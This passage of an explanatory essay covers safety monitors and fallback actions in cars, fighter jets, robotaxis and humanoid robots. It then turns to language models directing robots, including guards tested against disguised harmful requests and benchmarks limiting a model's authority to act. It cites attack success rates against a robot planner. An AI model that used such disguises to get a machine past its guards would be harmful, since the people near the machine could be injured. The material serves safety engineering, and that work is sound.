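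Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's system switched on. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system takes priority, depending on the circumstances, when both command emergency braking. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object was reclassified, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking to lessen an impact. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting the woman.

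According to Uber, removing the suppression caused no increase in false alarms. This suggests that the delay may have been unnecessary, but the evidence is weak because by then Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the stopping distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software can wait for a clearer view before deciding.

### Pulling up at the last instant

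The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, also waits before it acts, with much better results. It takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. In such crashes, the pilot may have fainted under high acceleration, lost track of which way is up or concentrated too hard on a target.

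An older F-16 system only warned the pilot to pull up, so it could not help a pilot who was unconscious. According to Fighter Sweep, the warning usually came late or at very low altitude, and the system gave some false alarms.

FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an effort to write open-source versions of the software, gives the design requirements in order of priority:

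1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make flying more dangerous. If it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, it disables itself, because a pull in the wrong direction could cause a crash.
2. *Do not interfere.* The system stays inactive unless a collision is imminent.
3. *Avoid ground collisions.*

Avoiding collisions, the purpose of the whole system, comes last in the order of priorities. According to the project, pilots switch off any system that constantly interferes with their flying, and then it protects nobody. Needless pull-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot. *Do not interfere* was a priority for the F-16's designers too, and the abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

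This order can save more lives. Suppose one system would prevent 98% of ground collisions if it were always on, but it annoys pilots so much that they fly with it off half the time, so it prevents only 49%. A system that intervenes less readily, and that pilots therefore always leave on, could miss 10% of collisions and still prevent far more than the first.

Auto GCAS avoids nuisance by acting very late. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and pulls up at the last moment when the manoeuvre will still work. Ignoring the time needed to roll level, the height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is roughly

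*h* = *v*²(1 − cos γ)/*a*

where *v* is its speed, γ is the angle of the dive and *a* is the acceleration that bends its path upwards. The F-16 pulls 5 g, of which about 4 g is left after gravity. At 250 m/s in a 60-degree dive, it loses about 800 metres, or 2,600 feet. In a 20-degree dive at the same speed, it loses about 100 metres. A fixed minimum height would therefore work badly. If engineers set it for steep dives, it would interrupt ordinary low flying, and if they set it for shallow dives, it would fire too late in steep ones.

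Popular Science reports two cases in which the system saved unconscious pilots after activating at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Even at those heights, an aircraft in a fast, steep dive may have been close to its last chance to recover. In the system's first save, according to Air Force Magazine, it pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack a fraction of a second before the aircraft would have hit the ground.

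Auto GCAS waits until the last moment when its manoeuvre can still succeed, then performs it in full. Uber's software instead waited one second after detecting an emergency, however little time was left, and then did not brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent the collision.

Auto GCAS also has an easier problem. The ground does not move, and a map shows where it is. An F-16 has so much thrust that one escape manoeuvre is enough, whereas slower aircraft need a choice of at least three. A conscious pilot can also override the system.

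Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, and the lower one is probably older. Counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, so the absence of crashes is better evidence. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s had no ground collisions in more than eight years with the system. Lockheed Martin does not say how often the system has pulled up needlessly.

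The US Navy has flight-tested a similar system on its older F/A-18 fighters and planned to start fitting it in 2026. The system warns the pilot first and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, reports that 16 of the 64 test flights, over both flat desert and mountains, focused on checking for nuisance activations, in which the system activates when nothing is wrong.

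### False braking in ordinary cars

Drivers in the United States face the same trade-off with automatic emergency braking, which is now standard on almost all new cars there. A 2021 law required the government to make it compulsory. In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which sets stricter performance standards than current systems have to meet.

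On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate, two years longer than before. The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in Perez's (2026) *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, calls the delay unnecessary and says it puts road users at further risk.

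High speed makes both kinds of error harder to avoid. The rule requires systems to activate at up to 90 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 115 metres to stop from that speed, four times as far as from 45 mph. To prevent a crash, the system therefore has to start braking while the object ahead is still distant and hard to identify.

The agency also investigated unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, and closed the investigation in July 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports 300 complaints when it opened in 2022. The agency counted 45 incident reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It concluded that the danger to drivers was low, because the cars had stayed in their lanes and had not slowed enough to cause a rear-end collision.

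Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to reduce the problem, and the fall in reports suggests they worked. But the figures cover any unexpected deceleration, not only emergency braking, and drivers who get used to a fault may stop reporting it. A carmaker can also reduce false braking either by improving the detector or by making it slower to fire, and the second method delays braking in real emergencies. The figures don't include missed emergencies, which a regulator would need to count to tell the two methods apart.

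### Monitoring an agent without wearing people out

People delay, ignore or switch off a monitor that interrupts too often. Uber delayed its car's braking because it feared false alarms, and the designers of Auto GCAS expected pilots to switch off a system that kept interfering. Developers of language-model agents face the same pressure when users complain about interruptions, and some users approve every prompt.

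If a monitor holds a software agent's payment for a second while it checks again, the money stays where it is, whereas Uber's car travelled nearly 20 metres during its second of suppression. Action suppression would have been a sensible design for most payments. Developers can therefore put a slower, more careful check behind a quick one. Suppose the quick check raises the 1,010 alarms in the first example, and the second check confirms 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. A person then has about 60 cases to review, of which nine or ten are real, instead of more than a thousand. However, the second check also wrongly clears about one real danger in twenty.

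Developers also need to test a monitor on a realistic mix of actions. If half the actions in a test set are dangerous, 99.9% of the alarms from the monitor in the first example will be real. In use, with 10 dangerous actions in a million, 99% of its alarms will be false.

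## When the fallback causes the harm

A monitor can fire at the right moment and still cause harm, because the fallback it starts is also an action. If an automated car detects a fault on a quiet street, stopping is probably the safest response, but on a railway crossing the car needs to keep going until it is clear of the rails. Pulling over makes sense when the car has stopped in fast traffic, but is very dangerous if someone is lying underneath it. Engineers can therefore verify a fallback only for a specified range of situations.

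### The crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled over in San Francisco with a woman trapped underneath it. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses both to reconstruct what happened.

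The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. Times in the table start from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

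| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The robotaxi hits her |
| 0.23 | Slowing | Its left front wheel runs over her |
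| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | Rising | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Not given | A mismatch between the wheels triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

Exponent calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, even with the delay in the brakes. The car issued the command about half a second later, after covering two-thirds of the distance to her.

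However, 0.78 seconds before impact is also when she landed in the lane, so a system that reacted only to her arrival there would have had no time to detect her. The software had a better chance earlier, because it had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan. At 4.8 seconds before impact, its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with its own route. After the Nissan hit her, the self-driving car still had about two seconds to start braking. It held its speed and then gently accelerated, while its tracking of her became intermittent. As in the Uber crash, the software lost track of somebody it had already detected.

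Exponent says in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. Cruise goes further, saying its car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman disagrees, and also criticises the car's behaviour before either collision. The car sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

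### Choosing the wrong fallback

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software had two main responses to a collision, which were to pull the car over out of traffic or to stop it where it was. It chose between them based on what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved and how serious the collision seemed. After this collision the car should have stayed still, but two errors led it to pull over.

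In one error, the software misjudged the point of impact, which it calculated from its tracking data just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the car that its lidars (laser scanners) could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It treated side impacts as less severe than frontal ones, so it selected a move to the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.

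The car was already in the outermost lane, so the manoeuvre should not have started. But because Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.

Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed this choice. After a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible person. Under its own rules, then, the car might just have hit somebody, yet it moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

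### What "minimal risk condition" means

The pullover was meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for the stable, stopped state an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot safely continue its trip. Koopman points out that a vehicle can meet this definition without minimizing risk. The definition, from the engineering society SAE International, requires only a stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and SAE says the document containing it is not a safety standard.

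The term describes a car's final state, but the car can do a lot of harm before reaching it. A Simplex fallback has to keep the machine inside the safe set throughout the manoeuvre. For a car pulling over, that set would have to exclude every state in which somebody is under the car. Cruise's software could not reliably detect a person there, so it could not have applied such a rule even if the designers had written one.

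Pulling over is still a reasonable response to many collisions, since another vehicle can hit a stationary car and a blocked lane can delay an ambulance. City officials had complained that Cruise's cars got in the way of emergency crews, and in August 2023 a line of stalled robotaxis clogged streets in San Francisco. Koopman suggests this criticism may have influenced the decision to let cars move again so quickly.

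### A stop for the wrong reason

The software could have continued the pullover for up to 100 feet, but a separate check on the wheels stopped the car after 20. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel's rotation drifted out of step with the others. After 5.8 seconds the software put the car into a degraded state, a mode intended for malfunctions. Exponent describes this as an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that the mode is defined as slowing gradually, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

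The check did not identify a trapped person, but it helped because it used the wheel sensors, which did not share the lidars' blind spot. Brooks's robot Allen, whose layers all relied on sonar, had no such protection. The check also helped partly by luck, because if the woman had been trapped clear of the wheels, they might have turned normally and the car might have dragged her much further.

### Two explanations of the cause

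Exponent concluded that the root cause of the second movement was the car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact, and that the map error was a contributing factor. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and updated the part that detects collisions. Cruise says the car would have remained stationary with the update.

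Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The company later estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 vehicles drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

Koopman accepts the sequence of events but blames the design, which let a car move off on its own after hitting something it treated as a possible person. He argues that mapping errors are inevitable, so the decision to move has to be safe despite them. The car should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, before moving. He also recommends a short wait so that remote staff can look at the situation.

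Koopman's explanation is more useful to designers of other fallbacks. A better classifier makes the wrong choice less likely, but a car that stays still can pull over later, whereas nobody can undo the injuries from a pullover. However, his rule would be hard for a car to satisfy unaided because its sensors work poorly close to its body, so it would often have to wait for a person.

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. If it had waited a few seconds, they would have had a chance to intervene, though they might not have used it. One of them saw the woman "flung onto hood", yet the remote team described the event as a minor collision.

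Neither account is ideal as evidence. Cruise paid for Exponent's analysis, which did not cover the company's overall approach to safety. Koopman had no data of his own and worked from a heavily redacted version of that analysis. Exponent does concede, in agreement with Koopman, that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not have driven on without investigating.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

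Staying still was at least a safe option for the robotaxi. A two-legged robot has no such option if its motors lose power, because it has to balance actively all the time and will fall over. The fall itself can injure somebody. If a rigid rod of length *L* topples from upright, its top end reaches the floor at a speed of

*v* = √(3*gL*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.75 metres tall, that is about 7 m/s, or 16 mph, and anyone within 1.75 metres could be in the way. A real robot's limp joints would probably buckle and soften the fall, so this is a rough figure for a bad case.

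The simplest emergency stop, called a category 0 stop, cuts the power immediately. Digit, a humanoid warehouse robot made by Agility Robotics, instead uses a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on while the machine slows down and then cuts it, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Digit's motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

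A controlled stop makes a two-legged robot less likely to fall than cutting the power does, but it depends on much more equipment. A switch that cuts the current works even when the software has crashed, whereas a controlled stop needs the battery, motors, sensors and balancing software to keep working a little longer. If the balancing software caused the emergency, the stop relies on the component that failed. Simplex assumes that the fallback is much simpler than the main controller, but even standing still is a difficult control problem for a walking robot.

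Agility Robotics has developed its safety equipment quickly. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety, meaning safety functions designed to work dependably when something goes wrong. Later versions added a separate controller for those functions.

*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, continuously checks for people and moves out of the way, stops or sits down when it detects one. Cutting the robot's power is much safer once it is down, because it has little distance left to fall. But it has to get down before the person is within reach, so the monitor must trigger early, just as a monitor in a car must allow for stopping distance.

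Agility's chief technology officer says the robot's response depends on the kind of human presence it detects. This allows a better choice of fallback, but a misclassification can trigger the wrong one, as it did in San Francisco. The available evidence for Digit 5 is the company's description and a promotional video, and neither includes a failure rate.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The standard was still a committee draft in June 2026. Agility, which helped to propose it, brings experience to the work but also has a commercial interest in the result.

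According to the ISO proposal, existing standards were not enough. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites.

The new draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, but humanoids are already operating elsewhere. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended", which suggests that the kick was an ordinary movement rather than a failed fallback. A fall can also damage the robot in ways that create new dangers. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a Chinese robot training for a competition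 ran into a wall, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks. The robot fell after hitting the wall, so an emergency stop did not knock it over.

周 and 张 (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, that China's industry ministry opened a consultation in December 2026 on plans for mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety. The consultation is about whether to start these standards projects, so it does not yet settle how a humanoid should stop.

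### An automatic correction that kept returning

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that a system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was supposed to act when the wings met the air at too steep an angle, but it took that angle from a single sensor, which was reading about 21 degrees too high. Each time the pilots brought the nose back up and released their trim switches, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. This happened more than 20 times. A pair of cut-out switches would have stopped MCAS, and the crew on the plane's previous flight had used them when the same fault occurred. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. Boeing later changed the system so that it compares two sensors, acts only once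 each time the angle becomes too steep, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull back.

### Checking, limiting and cancelling a fallback

Boeing's changes relate to three questions that apply to any fallback: whether it checks its own preconditions, how often it may act, and who can cancel it.

A precondition check should look for evidence that the action is safe. If the sensors cannot see under the car, failing to detect a person is weak evidence that nobody is there. The check should also use a different sensor from the one that triggered the fallback. Designers have to decide what happens if the check fails. Auto GCAS can switch itself off and leave the flying to the pilot. A two-legged robot that cannot verify that it is safe to sit down still has to act to keep its balance.

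Limiting the size of each action does not limit their combined effect. MCAS could move the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, but repeated pushes added up. Allowing only one push suits MCAS because pilots can fly without it, but the same limit would be dangerous for emergency brakes, which may have to activate several times in one journey. A better rule for brakes might be to count the activations that fail to improve the situation and, after a set number, alert a person or try another fallback. The Lion Air pilots' repeated corrections were strong evidence that MCAS was wrong, but the system was not designed to use them.

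To cancel a fallback, a person needs a working control, enough time to use it and some understanding of what the machine is doing. Cruise's remote staff had no time before the car moved off, and the Lion Air pilots had a switch but no description of the system it would have stopped. Cancelling can also leave the machine in a dangerous position. When the robotaxi stopped, one of its tyres was resting on the woman's leg, and emergency workers asked the remote staff to keep the car still until they could free her. Halting a software task halfway can likewise leave things worse than finishing it or never starting it.

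## Language models that direct robots and machines

The roboticists' designs apply most directly when a language model plans for a machine and a conventional controller moves it. The model replaces the planner, and the lower layers can stay mostly the same.

### One instruction, from words to motors

Suppose a nurse in a care home tells a robot to take the white box of tablets from the trolley to the resident in room 4. The language model turns this into a series of calls to functions that the robot's programmers have written: go to the trolley, pick up the white box, go to room 4, hand over the box. Navigation software turns "go to room 4" into a route and then into a new velocity twenty times a second. The motor drives turn each velocity into electric currents. At every level, something can reject or limit what comes from above:

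| Level | What it receives | What it can reject or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plan check | The list of function calls | A step that breaks a stated rule, such as entering the medicine store |
| Function | One call, such as "go to room 4" | A place that is not on the map or that the robot cannot reach |
| Safety filter | A velocity | Approaching a person too fast |
| Motor drive | A speed or force to produce | A grip stronger than a set limit |

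The lower levels work the same way regardless of what caused the model's command. If the model sends a command to move at 2 m/s when a person is just ahead, a control barrier function reduces the speed, whether the command resulted from a map-reading error or a malicious user's instructions.

Each level also needs to report back to the model. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes tests of language models controlling simulated robots. When the testers removed feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The average number of planning decisions rose from 17 to 36, and the average time rose from 33 minutes to 58 minutes.

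Suppose the white box contains another resident's tablets. The robot drives at the same speed, grips with the same force and stops at the same distance from the resident as it would with the right box. A safety filter checks positions, speeds and forces, which are identical in the two deliveries, so no adjustment of its limits would block the wrong delivery and still allow the right one.

A simple check can still catch this error if somebody has anticipated it. The function that hands over the box could check the box's barcode against the resident's prescription without a language model. But nobody can list every harm that depends on meaning. For example, the robot might leave a full cup of tea where a blind resident will knock it over, or read out a diagnosis in front of visitors.

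### Safety rules as constraints on a plan

RoboGuard, a system that Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, applies general rules to particular surroundings. The designers write a few rules in English, such as not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas. A second language model reads these rules, the robot's list of functions and its current map, and writes specific constraints in temporal logic. If the map shows a person in region 3, the rule about harm might become

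□ ¬ goto(region_3)

which means "at every step, do not go to region 3".

Ordinary software turns the constraint into a finite state machine and feeds it the plan one step at a time. If the plan is to visit region 1 and then region 3, the first step leaves the machine in an acceptable state. The second moves it to an unacceptable state that it can never leave, so RoboGuard rejects the plan. The published algorithm then replaces the whole plan with the safety constraints alone, so one forbidden step can remove all the harmless ones too.

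An earlier system, *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), also enforced temporal-logic constraints on robots controlled by language models. According to Ravichandran and colleagues, such systems need someone to list the constraints in advance, whereas RoboGuard writes them as the map changes. In one test, a user told a wheeled robot to find a person and run into them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint and blocked the approach.

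In simulation, the team tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour with ten wordings each in three environments. The unguarded planner carried out 1.3% of the requests when they were plain and 92.3% when the team used its strongest method of disguising them. RoboGuard cut the second rate to 2.3%, though the rate was 5.2% when the attacker could also see the guard's internal state.

On the physical robot, none of 35 disguised requests succeeded, and the robot completed all ten safe tasks. Both samples are small. If 5% of attacks worked, 35 in a row would still fail about one time in six. A guard that wrongly blocked one safe task in ten would still allow all ten about a third of the time, so the test gives little information about false alarms.

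Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always enforces the constraints it receives. Failures therefore come from the first stage, when the language model writes a wrong constraint or leaves one out. Some tests, for example, depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the guard model was not asked to reason step by step, the success rate of attacks in the office tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

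RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, because it creates no constraint for a person who is missing from the map. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software pass on its uncertainty and report "unknown" when it cannot determine what is there, so that later components do not treat a doubtful detection as fact. A guard could then treat an unexamined corridor as possibly occupied.

The constraint on region 3 does not limit how fast the robot may drive through region 2. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may not suit dangers that depend on a machine's dynamics. A robot with RoboGuard therefore still needs a lower-level safety filter.

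### Trying an action on a simulated plant

In a chemical plant, engineers have usually written down the equipment's limits, and they may also have a simulator. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, use both to check a language model's response to faults. In one of their case studies, conventional controllers hold a reactor's temperature, liquid level and inflow at target values by adjusting valves and a pump. The model can only propose new targets, and each proposal goes through several steps:

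1. Monitoring software detects the fault and starts the recovery process.
2. The model reads a description of the plant and the fault, and proposes new targets.
3. A simulator applies them to a copy of the reactor with the same fault.
4. Fixed rules check the result for broken limits, slow recovery and commands the equipment cannot follow.
5. If the proposal fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to a limit of five retries.
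6. If it finds no acceptable proposal in time, a fallback takes over.

In one run, deposits in the reactor gradually made it less able to lose heat. The cooling system was near its maximum and the temperature was still rising. The approved proposal reduced the inflow, which slowed the heating but also lowered production.

The team tested two small language models on three faults, with ten simulated runs each:

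| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits reduce cooling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Weak pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

A run counts as a failure if the fallback had to take over, even if the reactor kept operating. The table therefore shows how often the model solved the problem, and the plant may have been safe more often than that. Both models are well behind current ones, so the arrangement is more informative than the scores.

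Telling the model why its proposal was rejected helped only when its mistakes were occasional. With the stuck valve, GPT-4.1-mini always succeeded, after about two retries on average, but GPT-4o-mini never recovered after its first proposal failed. In a second case study, on a plant that mixes liquids, GPT-4o-mini always switched on the equipment it needed but also kept starting a pump that was wearing out. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the model to the equipment on its chosen recovery path.

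Recovery took about 50 seconds on the reactor, which is acceptable only because the conventional controllers kept running and the temperature changed slowly. A bigger weakness is that the simulator can check responses only to faults that engineers have modelled. The plant in these tests was also simulated, so the simulator probably matched it better than it would match a real reactor.

### A correct diagnosis and a forbidden action

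Simulation can show that an action will cool the reactor, but not whether the model has permission to take it. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the fault-recovery study, propose a way to test this. They judge the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because a model may correctly recognise a loss of cooling but then rely on a flow reading that the plant has flagged as suspect, or skip a required step.

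Each proposal has to pass five checks. The record must be complete, the evidence valid and the hazard understood, the action must be permitted, and its physical consequences must be acceptable. A proposal that fails any of them gets no score at all. One that passes them all gets

*A* = 0.15*s*₁ + 0.15*s*₂ + 0.20*s*₃ + 0.30*s*₄ + 0.20*s*₅

where *s*₁ to *s*₄ grade the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the permissibility of the action and its consequences, and *s*₅ grades its usefulness. If the formula were applied to everything, a forbidden action with zero for permissibility and full marks elsewhere would score 0.80. Rosenblatt's voting scheme has the same problem.

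ADMITBench defines three levels of authority for a model: advising, proposing corrections for a person to approve, and acting within fixed limits. A model's authority can shrink during an emergency, for instance if the sensors become unreliable, but the model cannot gain authority by asserting that it must act. Checking a reading, waiting and referring the matter to a person all count as valid actions. One test case, about a distillation column, requires the model to refer the problem to someone else.

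The same approach would suit the robot with the tablets, where the right action depends on the prescription and on who may dispense medicine. But someone has to write down those facts and permissions for every site, and a mistake in them produces a wrong verdict. ADMITBench covers two plants, both described by the team that built the benchmark. Misra and colleagues report no scores for any model, so it is not yet known how often models pair a correct diagnosis with a forbidden action.

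### A slow model above a learned motor policy

Programmers wrote the functions that the care-home robot's model calls. Many newer robots use a *motor policy* in place of some or all of such code. A motor policy is a neural network trained to turn camera images or instructions into movements.

The robot maker Figure announced Helix in February 2025. In this system, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. A smaller network adjusts the movement of the robot's upper body 200 times a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from March 2025, is similarly divided into a slow network that runs about 10 times a second and a fast one that runs 120 times a second.

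Helix's slow and fast models run at speeds similar to those of a planner and a reactive controller, but unlike a planner, the slow model sends the fast one a list of numbers whose meaning both networks learned in training. RoboGuard could not check that list, because it contains no named step such as "go to region 3".

Google DeepMind has kept a more readable connection between planning and movement in its Gemini Robotics models. In the September 2025 version, a reasoning model planned the task and sent each step in ordinary language to a vision-language-action model, which produced the movements. A plan check could examine those sentences. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) describe the newer reasoning model as better at understanding video, directing tools and coordinating several robots. Its companion motor model controls the whole body, "from feet to fingertips",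 according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026).

The latest motor model came out in November 2026, and Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents it as more dexterous, reliable and safe. Reliability and safety are different, however. Suppose a humanoid packed parts on a production line with 96% success. One failure in 25 might be tolerable if it meant a dropped part, but the success rate wouldn't show whether a failure was a dropped part or a blow to a worker.

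A learned controller can also accept commands that other software can check. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes NVIDIA's HOVER, a network that turns motion instructions into rapid motor signals. The instructions can be joint angles, positions for the head and hands, or a walking velocity, and they can come from a joystick or another model. A safety filter could limit the walking velocity before HOVER receives it.

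When Google DeepMind introduced the first Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it listed avoiding collisions, limiting contact forces and keeping the robot stable as classic safety measures. It said its reasoning model could be connected to separate low-level controllers, specific to each robot, that enforce these measures. This leaves much of the work of enforcing them to whoever builds the robot.

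A force limit also needs a way to measure force, which the motor policy may not have. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the creator of a set of robot challenges says that the company Physical Intelligence used vision alone, even for inserting a key. A separate force limit on such a robot could use motor current, which Alfred used to detect collisions.

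### What testing a learned controller can establish

Learned controllers can get far more practice than hand-written ones. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how the company trained a network to walk by running thousands of simulated robots at once. The robots differed in physical properties and dealt with varied terrain, trips, slips and shoves. A few hours of computing gave the network years of simulated experience, and it then worked on the physical robot without further adjustment.

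Alfred had nothing like that experience, but its safety rule was only five lines long, and anyone who read them could confirm that it would stop for an obstacle close in front. A network has no such lines to read, so its testers can report only that it stopped in the situations they tried, most of which may have been simulated. Retraining can also change behaviour they have already tested, a problem that Brooks's group avoided with Genghis.

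A learned policy may also produce movements for a task it cannot do, without any sign that it is failing. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Anthropic's tests. MolmoAct, a learned policy for a robot arm, did well on a standard set of 40 simulated kitchen tasks but completed none of the three new tasks the team made from the same kitchen scenes. Gat required a reactive controller to detect its own failures, but with a policy like this, some other component has to detect them.

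### When the slow model overrides the fast one

Berman and colleagues tested whether a language model could be that component. The language model could accept, adjust or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. The higher layer could therefore override the lower one, as in subsumption.

On the 40 familiar tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the language models. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did worse than two older Claude models because it replaced too many good movements. On the new tasks, where MolmoAct's movements needed correcting, Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant share. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often when it was failing as when it was doing well. A higher layer should therefore be allowed to override a lower one only if it can tell when the lower one is wrong, and the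 two sets of tasks can be used to measure that ability.

Without a fast controller beneath it, a language model's slow responses limit what it can do. Berman and colleagues estimate that driving a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models they tested issued one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the team paused the simulator while the models responded. A physical robot walking at 0.5 m/s would cover 1.25 to 2.5 metres between commands.

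On a physical four-legged robot, the models therefore sent walking commands to a pretrained network that moved the legs. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can in front of the robot and judged it to be safely to the left of a crosshair on the camera image. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres until the team stopped it. In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast detected the table it was looking for reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door, but the team stopped it before it hit the glass.

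A distance sensor and a rule to stop would probably have prevented the collision with the can. The glass door is harder to detect because laser light can pass through it and a scanner may miss it, but a sonar facing the door squarely should get an echo. Neither danger depended on the meaning of the instruction, so a simple reflex with the right sensor could handle both without correcting the model's reasoning.

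### Language models driving a humanoid

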